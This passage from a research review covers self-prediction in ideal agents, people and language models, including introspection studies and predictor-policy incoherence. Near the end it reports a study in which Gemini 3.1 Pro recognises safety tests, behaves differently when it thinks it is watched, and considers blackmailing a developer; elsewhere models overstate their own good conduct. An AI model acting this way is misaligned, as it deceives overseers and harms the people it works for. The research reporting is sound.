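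In this case an agent should cooperate once the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to be a copy. Cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting against a copy, and 1 less against a player whose policy is independent. The threshold of 3/4 for m still holds, because an independent player who cooperates half the time matches the agent's act half the time, so a 50 per cent chance of a copy makes m exactly 3/4.

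Suppose the prior probability that the two agents are copies is 10 per cent, and that one policy in twenty in the pool always defects while the others look like coin tosses. Both agents start by defecting. Each time they make the same move, it becomes more probable that they are copies, because independent players would often have differed. The probability is about 40 per cent after three rounds and just over 50 per cent after four, so the agents defect four times and then cooperate for ever. If the prior probability had been below about 4.8 per cent, they would have defected for ever, because the evidence could never have ruled out an independent player who always defects.

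These agents illustrate a new kind of equilibrium, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In it, each player's policy is best according to her own mixture of universes when she treats her actions as evidence, and her mixture correctly predicts what actually happens. Endless mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium if each player believes that her defection would be evidence that the other player defects too.

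Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for repeated games in which the players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. The theorem requires each player's mixture to contain a grain of truth, now about a universe that includes the player herself, and to give positive probability to every possible history. Then, for any margin of error, there is a time after which the players are very likely to be within that margin of such an equilibrium. If they all use the same mixture, they also come to behave almost as if they agreed on what an untried action would be evidence of.

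The grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy here than for an ordinary environment, because changing the prior weights changes what the agent does and therefore the universe it has to predict. Without an oracle, the attempt to satisfy it fails. Meulemans and colleagues cite work by Wyeth and Hutter in 2025 on an agent that mixes all the universes a program can express. No program can compute that agent's planning, so its mixture leaves out the universes that contain it.

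Giving the universes access to a reflective oracle solves the problem, as it did for Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions only about the forecasts of one mixture, whose hypotheses can consult that same oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't have to supply probabilities for programs that never finish. But with this inductor, all the agents must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

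### Acts that the agent never tries

The equilibrium requires correct beliefs only about what actually happens. Suppose that after many rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to its own defection in the next round. If it splits this into 0.0009 for both players defecting and 0.0001 for defecting alone, then defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and cooperating is clearly better. If it instead assigns 0.0001 to both defecting and 0.0009 to defecting alone, defecting is worth 2.8, and the agent should defect. Agents with these two sets of beliefs make almost the same forecasts, and a long record of cooperation provides little evidence about which of them is right about defecting.

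The five-and-ten problem has the same source, since the agent there also relies on a ratio of two tiny probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues claim to avoid the question of what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output. Their agent is uncertain which policy it is running, so it can work out which universes are compatible with each act and choose the act that is evidence of being in the best of them. It behaves as if it were choosing which universe to live in. This works well while the agent is uncertain about its own policy. But as it learns that policy, fewer plausible universes remain in which it acts differently, and its judgement of those other acts depends more on its prior.

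False beliefs about untried actions do less harm in the repeated games with known payoffs that Kalai and Lehrer studied, where players with separate beliefs still end up close to ordinary Nash play. This protection disappears when agents must also learn their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, however bad, then form a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may never test its belief that any other action leads to disaster, as in the example from Leike and colleagues. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may also regard any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe.

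The obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment. Thompson sampling gets some agents out of these traps. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting the method to their agents for future work, and warn that random experiments can do an agent permanent damage. Demski and Garrabrant's examples of exploration already suggest a further difficulty for evidential agents. If one twin defects because of a private coin toss, it learns how the other behaves when their choices are no longer linked, but little about what happens when both decide to defect.

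Agents that rely on forecasts of themselves can get stuck in another way. In the two-door example, if Self-AIXI never gets to practise the choice between 10 and 2, it goes through door A every time and never finds out that it would have taken the 10. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but an agent that looks no further could still fail when a similar choice is three steps away.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur for any fixed number of steps. For some computable environment and some choice of the language that defines simplicity, the agent never approaches the best policy, even though its hypotheses include the truth. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that their assumption about unusual acts would fail only for exotic sets of hypotheses. The theorem refutes this, because it applies to Self-AIXI with Solomonoff's prior, the standard choice. Cole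 Wyeth described the same failure without a rigorous proof in a forum post at about the same time.

An agent can escape this problem by looking further ahead and calculating more exactly as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge without the assumption about unusual acts. But this brings back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. An agent's accurate forecast of its own actions can replace planning only where its past behaviour is a good guide, and past behaviour is a poor guide to choices the agent has always avoided.

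### Accurate only in the long run

All these results about self-prediction are asymptotic. If the agent's mixture contains a grain of truth, then with probability 1 its forecasts of its own actions converge to its actual policy, and its other forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The usual Bayesian bound on total error also applies, but it doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so an agent could predict itself well for a million steps and then fail when it meets a new kind of choice.

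A computer can't meet the conditions exactly either. The agents need an oracle that no program can compute, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical substitute, such as a neural network, will probably lack the grain of truth. They compare their mixture to the large sequence models behind current AI systems, which also predict both what they will observe and what they will do. But those models learn by gradual adjustment on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating over a single life, and nobody knows how much of the theory applies to models trained this way. The agents also have to share an oracle to predict each other. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a kind of consistency computed in advance, and they would like to find agents that can reach it through their own interactions.

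## Experiments on people and language models predicting themselves (1980–2026)

Unlike ideal agents such as Self-AIXI, people and real AI systems can be tested on how well they predict themselves. Experiments can measure whether a person or AI system predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same data would, and whether making the prediction changes that behaviour. Psychologists have studied both questions, while AI researchers have mostly studied the first, using tests in which the prediction cannot affect the behaviour being predicted.

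### Volunteers, voters and roommates

For *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), Sherman telephoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana, divided into groups of a few dozen. He asked one group to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 4 per cent agreed. He asked another group only to predict how they would respond to that request, and 48 per cent predicted that they would agree. When they received the real request a few days later, 31 per cent agreed. Their predictions were 44 points above the rate for people who had not been asked to predict, but only 17 points above their own rate, because making the prediction had raised agreement by 27 points.

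The effect also worked in the other direction. In another of Sherman's experiments, students predicted whether they would write an essay against their own opinions. They expected to refuse more often than other students actually refused, and when asked to write it, they did refuse more often.

Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the same thing with voting. Just before the 1984 presidential election, they asked some Ohio State University students whether they expected to vote. Of the students they asked, 86.7 per cent voted, compared with 61.5 per cent of a group they didn't ask. The experiment had only about 60 students, split into two groups of about 30, so chance alone makes the 25-point difference uncertain by about 20 points either way.

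Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout*, repeated the experiment before the 2000 presidential primaries with a much larger sample that was more representative of the American electorate. They found no evidence that asking people to predict whether they would vote raised turnout. Primaries differ from presidential elections, and students may be easier to sway than older voters with settled habits, so the first result could still hold for some people, but it is not a good reason to expect a 25-point increase in general.

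Neither voting experiment tested whether people know themselves better than others do. Vallone, Griffin and colleagues (1990) came closer in *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others*, where 92 students forecast what they and their roommates would do later in the academic year, such as going to the beach. On average, the students were 78.7 per cent confident in their forecasts about themselves, and 69.1 per cent of these came true. They were 77.4 per cent confident in their forecasts about their roommates, and 66.3 per cent of those came true. Both kinds of forecast were about ten points too confident, and the overconfidence was clearest in forecasts that went against what most students did.

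An advantage of 2.8 points is small, considering how much more a student knows about herself than about her roommate. Some of it may not even come from self-knowledge, because every student made forecasts and may then have acted to match them. In a smaller experiment by Griffin and Tversky (1992), 24 people played games in which they could cooperate or defect. They forecast their own moves with 81 per cent accuracy and their partners' with 68 per cent, though they were almost equally confident of both. The gap may be larger here because the players were forecasting choices they were about to make, and a person who has nearly decided has information that nobody else has.

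### A model against a second model trained on its answers

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and experimenters can give an outsider far more data about it than a roommate has about a person. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used this to design the test that most later work responds to. They asked a model about a hypothetical prompt, for example what the second letter of its answer would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". They ran the real prompt separately to get the model's actual answer. If it answers "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u".

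Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, both should predict the first model about equally well on new kinds of task. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

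In a second experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had been trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

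The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they forecast the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. When asked to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user questioned it, Llama scored 74.5 per cent and GPT-4o scored 76.5. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, in which it works out internally what it would answer and then computes the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures, because the computation that produces a single word of output has room for a one-word answer but not for a whole film review. Any machine that predicts itself by running a copy of itself faces a similar limit.

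These results concern only accuracy. The model gives its forecast in one conversation and its answer in another, with no memory of the first, so the answer can't depend on the forecast. The response map f is therefore constant, as in third-party prediction, and the only unusual thing is that the predictor and the target are the same network.

### Is it the self, or just similarity?

A system has *privileged self-access* if it can get information about itself that outsiders can't. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a more precise version of this idea to define introspection. A system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

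*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comşa and Shanahan, requires only that an internal state cause an accurate report of itself. Song and her co-authors object that a patient who reads his own thermometer would then count as introspecting, though a nurse could read it just as well. They tested whether a model can judge its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, better than another model can. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always reported "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

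*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises a more direct problem for Binder and colleagues. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model. If Llama and GPT-4o each predict other models' behavior from their own, each will predict itself best, even if neither has special access to its own workings. A fair test would compare a model's predictions of itself with those made by a different but nearly identical model.

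Some open models come in versions that differ only in the random numbers their training started from, so a model can be compared with a close relative. Song and her co-authors tested 21 open models. They measured the probability each model gave to two sentences or two possible next words, then asked it which was more grammatical or more likely. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a close relative. The match improved the more similar two models were, but being the same model added nothing further.

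This null result is well controlled, but the models weren't trained to predict themselves, and Binder's models also showed little ability to do so before training. The result therefore offers a possible explanation for Binder's finding but doesn't show that the explanation is correct. A decisive test would repeat Binder's training with a nearly identical model as the outside predictor.

Work from early 2026 favours self-access but leaves the same gap. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models with no special training to forecast the next few words they would write and the choices they would make in moral dilemmas. The models forecast themselves better than other models forecast them (p = 0.021), but the other models hadn't seen the target's answers, and the study didn't control for similarity. In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to forecast immediately what it would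 choose after thinking at length. These forecasts matched its considered choices more closely than its snap choices did. This is a real ability, though the model may have been forecasting what careful thinkers in general would choose.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations. A target model answered a question and explained its answer, and other models used the explanation to predict the target's answer in an altered case. In all five model families, the target's own explanation helped the predictors more than another model's explanation of the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to quit, for different reasons. When the experimenters changed her education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the target's new answer right with its own explanation and wrong with the other model's.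 But the other model could rely only on its own way of weighing the facts, so similarity could also account for this result.

Researchers also disagree about whether a real advantage in self-prediction, if there is one, should be called introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but he attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned and doesn't think it shows awareness of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), likewise say that self-simulation would give privileged access without any part of the model monitoring another part. They also found that in some tests where models had seemed to report their hidden states, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well. For forecasting,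 the label matters little, because a model that can simulate its own one-word answer has a shortcut that an outsider lacks.

### The tests of late 2026

Tests of newer models haven't established that they have self-access. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered an arithmetic problem with 623. When a short misleading sentence was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models predicted that the sentence would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that it would use one of Python's built-in functions in a piece of code, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

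Raw accuracy can hide such weaknesses. If added sentences change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, a model that always forecasts "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore count only the improvement over such a rule. Training raised that score in three families of open model. But when they trained models to forecast each other, a stronger model could forecast Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage in the comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on one type of question.

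*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to forecast broader tendencies in their own behaviour, such as how often they drop a correct answer when a user pushes back, or lie under pressure. The study measured these rates for twelve entries from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and correlated them with the forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they did not track the rates.

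| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

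Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and the word "you" made its answers more flattering to itself. When models had only a description, they forecast rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The three frontier models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge over the smaller ones, although the margin of error does not rule out a small gain.

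Some of these tendencies hardly differ between models, so a self-forecast can add little. But in customer service, for example, most of the reliable variation in how AI agents follow company policies was specific to each model, and the models still forecast it badly. Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves.

These findings conflict with Binder's less than they seem to. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training and got similar gains, with Llama's accuracy on single prompts rising from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. But the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that training can connect a single answer to a report because the answer exists in the computation that produces it, while a rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any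 one computation. A model would have to learn such a rate from records, as an outsider does. In their tests, a separate model that read a target's record predicted the target's behaviour better than the target did from the same record.

So the evidence for an advantage is strongest for short answers after training, although Song's objection about similarity is still open there. There is little evidence of an advantage for general conduct. The October 2026 paper *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* still describes privileged access in language models as a matter of debate.

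### When learning to forecast changes the behaviour

In every test of language models so far in this section, the model does not see the forecast when it acts. Blandfort and Pawar list this among their assumptions, and note that surveys of people sometimes violate it. Even when the forecast is hidden, training a model to forecast may change how it acts, because the same network does both.

Researchers trained four language models on records of how readily each one says "yes" to a question regardless of its content, then measured the tendency again and found that it had changed. It shifted by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma. The same feedback loop arises when a company retrains a model on data the model has influenced, except that the data here describe the model's own behaviour.

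Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's forecasts of itself partly describe its behaviour before the training. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. But the forecasts of Llama, which changed most, correlated less with its old behaviour (0.74) than with its new behaviour (0.93). Perhaps training moved Llama's behaviour towards its forecasts, as Sherman's question did with the volunteers, or perhaps its forecasts changed along with its behaviour for some other reason. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round of training, so nobody knows whether further rounds would reach a fixed point.

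Zeng and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem. They took their training answers from the model before training and tested whether re-measuring its behaviour during training would help. It made no significant difference. How much a model's behaviour shifts seems to depend on the model and the training.

### Planning for somebody else's mistakes

Prediction and action are most closely linked when a model's forecast is its action. Engineers can turn a model that predicts text or game records into an agent by asking it what a successful player would do next, then having it take that action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can play badly even if it perfectly predicts the players in its data.

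Their example is a game of three rounds. In each round, the player puts down a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever she plays next, and any other sequence loses. The best plan is therefore to play three diamonds.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Of every 16 players, eight start with a heart, and four of them win. The other eight start with a diamond, and only two of them play two more diamonds and win. So two winners in six started with a diamond, and an agent that copies winners starts with one only a third of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always finish correctly, because every winner who started that way did. It usually avoids the better opening because most players who started that way lost. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*,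 a mismatch between the later play the model predicts and the later play it would produce.

Training the model on its own winning games improves its play, whereas a larger model or more records of the same players wouldn't, since its predictions about those players are already right. The model now always completes three diamonds once it has played the first, so each round of training doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond. Its chance of doing so rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and its chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to a best policy in any game with finitely many situations, actions and rounds, if the first policy gives every action some chance. Self-AIXI made the same kind of mistake with the two doors.

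They tried the method on noughts and crosses. A small network learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. They trained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. When it went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. When it went second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there.

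The experiment supports the practical advice better than the explanation. Its measure of incoherence compares how the model plays when told to aim for a win with how it plays otherwise. For the first player, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63, while the score kept increasing. The theorem guarantees only that incoherence eventually vanishes, so this result doesn't contradict it. But the model may have improved because it had better games to copy.

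Douglas and colleagues got a cleaner result for a related fault, which other researchers had described in 2021. An agent that imitates experts may treat its own guess as a sign of knowledge that only the experts had. In the test, experts opened a padlock whose last five switches followed a secret code. The model learned that the lock opens soon after somebody flips those switches, so it expected success after flipping them at random. Training the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. It opened the lock 17 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent before, because it still didn't know the code.

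They left full-scale language models to later work, and no one seems to have published a test of predictor-policy incoherence in such models since. Developers already train chat models on their own outputs for other reasons, which should reduce this incoherence if the theory applies to them, but how much remains is unknown.

### Are language models self-predictors?

A 2026 forum post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that a language model's agency consists entirely of prediction. On this view, a model produces whatever text makes the most coherent world, given what it has read so far, and does not try to maximise any reward or utility. Training and social interaction push the model to include itself in that world, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect of the model.

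The post defines an action as a belief that is more likely to come true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it leads the arm to move. A goal is something the predictor expects to happen because of its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. The sunrise isn't a goal, because it will come anyway. FixDT treats actions in much the same way.

The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognises that a test is artificial. The model avoided the bait when it took the scene for a trap, but was more likely to misbehave when it took the scene for a puzzle or a simulation. Even when it believed it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. In one case it recognised a safety test, saw the chance to blackmail a developer and wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." The post argues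 that an agent with stable preferences would not behave so differently across settings. It also cites *The Artificial Self*, a paper in which changing the description of who the model is affected harmful conduct about as much as changing its goal did.

These findings fit the theory, but they also fit other theories. An agent with perfectly stable preferences may blackmail a fictional developer and spare a real one, because only the real one gets hurt. A model rewarded in training for following instructions might also treat a puzzle as an instruction to play along. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need a case where the most expected continuation differs from the most rewarded one, and the post reports no such test. In neither study was the model asked to predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's results count against the claim that models are developing accurate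 self-models, though a model might anticipate its actions internally without being able to describe them.

The post states that it has no mathematical model and can't yet handle long-term goals. For example, a child who will win an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to, so winning isn't her goal by the post's definition. The post suggests that a persistent bias towards believing "I will win" could act as a goal and make her other beliefs about diet and training consistent with it. A commenter adds that a predictor with limited computing power must stop modelling itself at some depth and use a rough approximation, so it can't eliminate all inconsistency between its self-model and its behaviour.

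The claim that such a system acts to reduce its prediction error has a deeper problem. A language model usually picks its next word at random, using the probabilities it has just computed. Those probabilities are a correct forecast of the pick whatever they are, as with the machine whose response map is f(p) = p. Accuracy about its own next word therefore can't explain why it writes one thing rather than another. If the explanation is a biased starting belief, the theory must also explain where the bias comes from. Reward during training is one obvious candidate.
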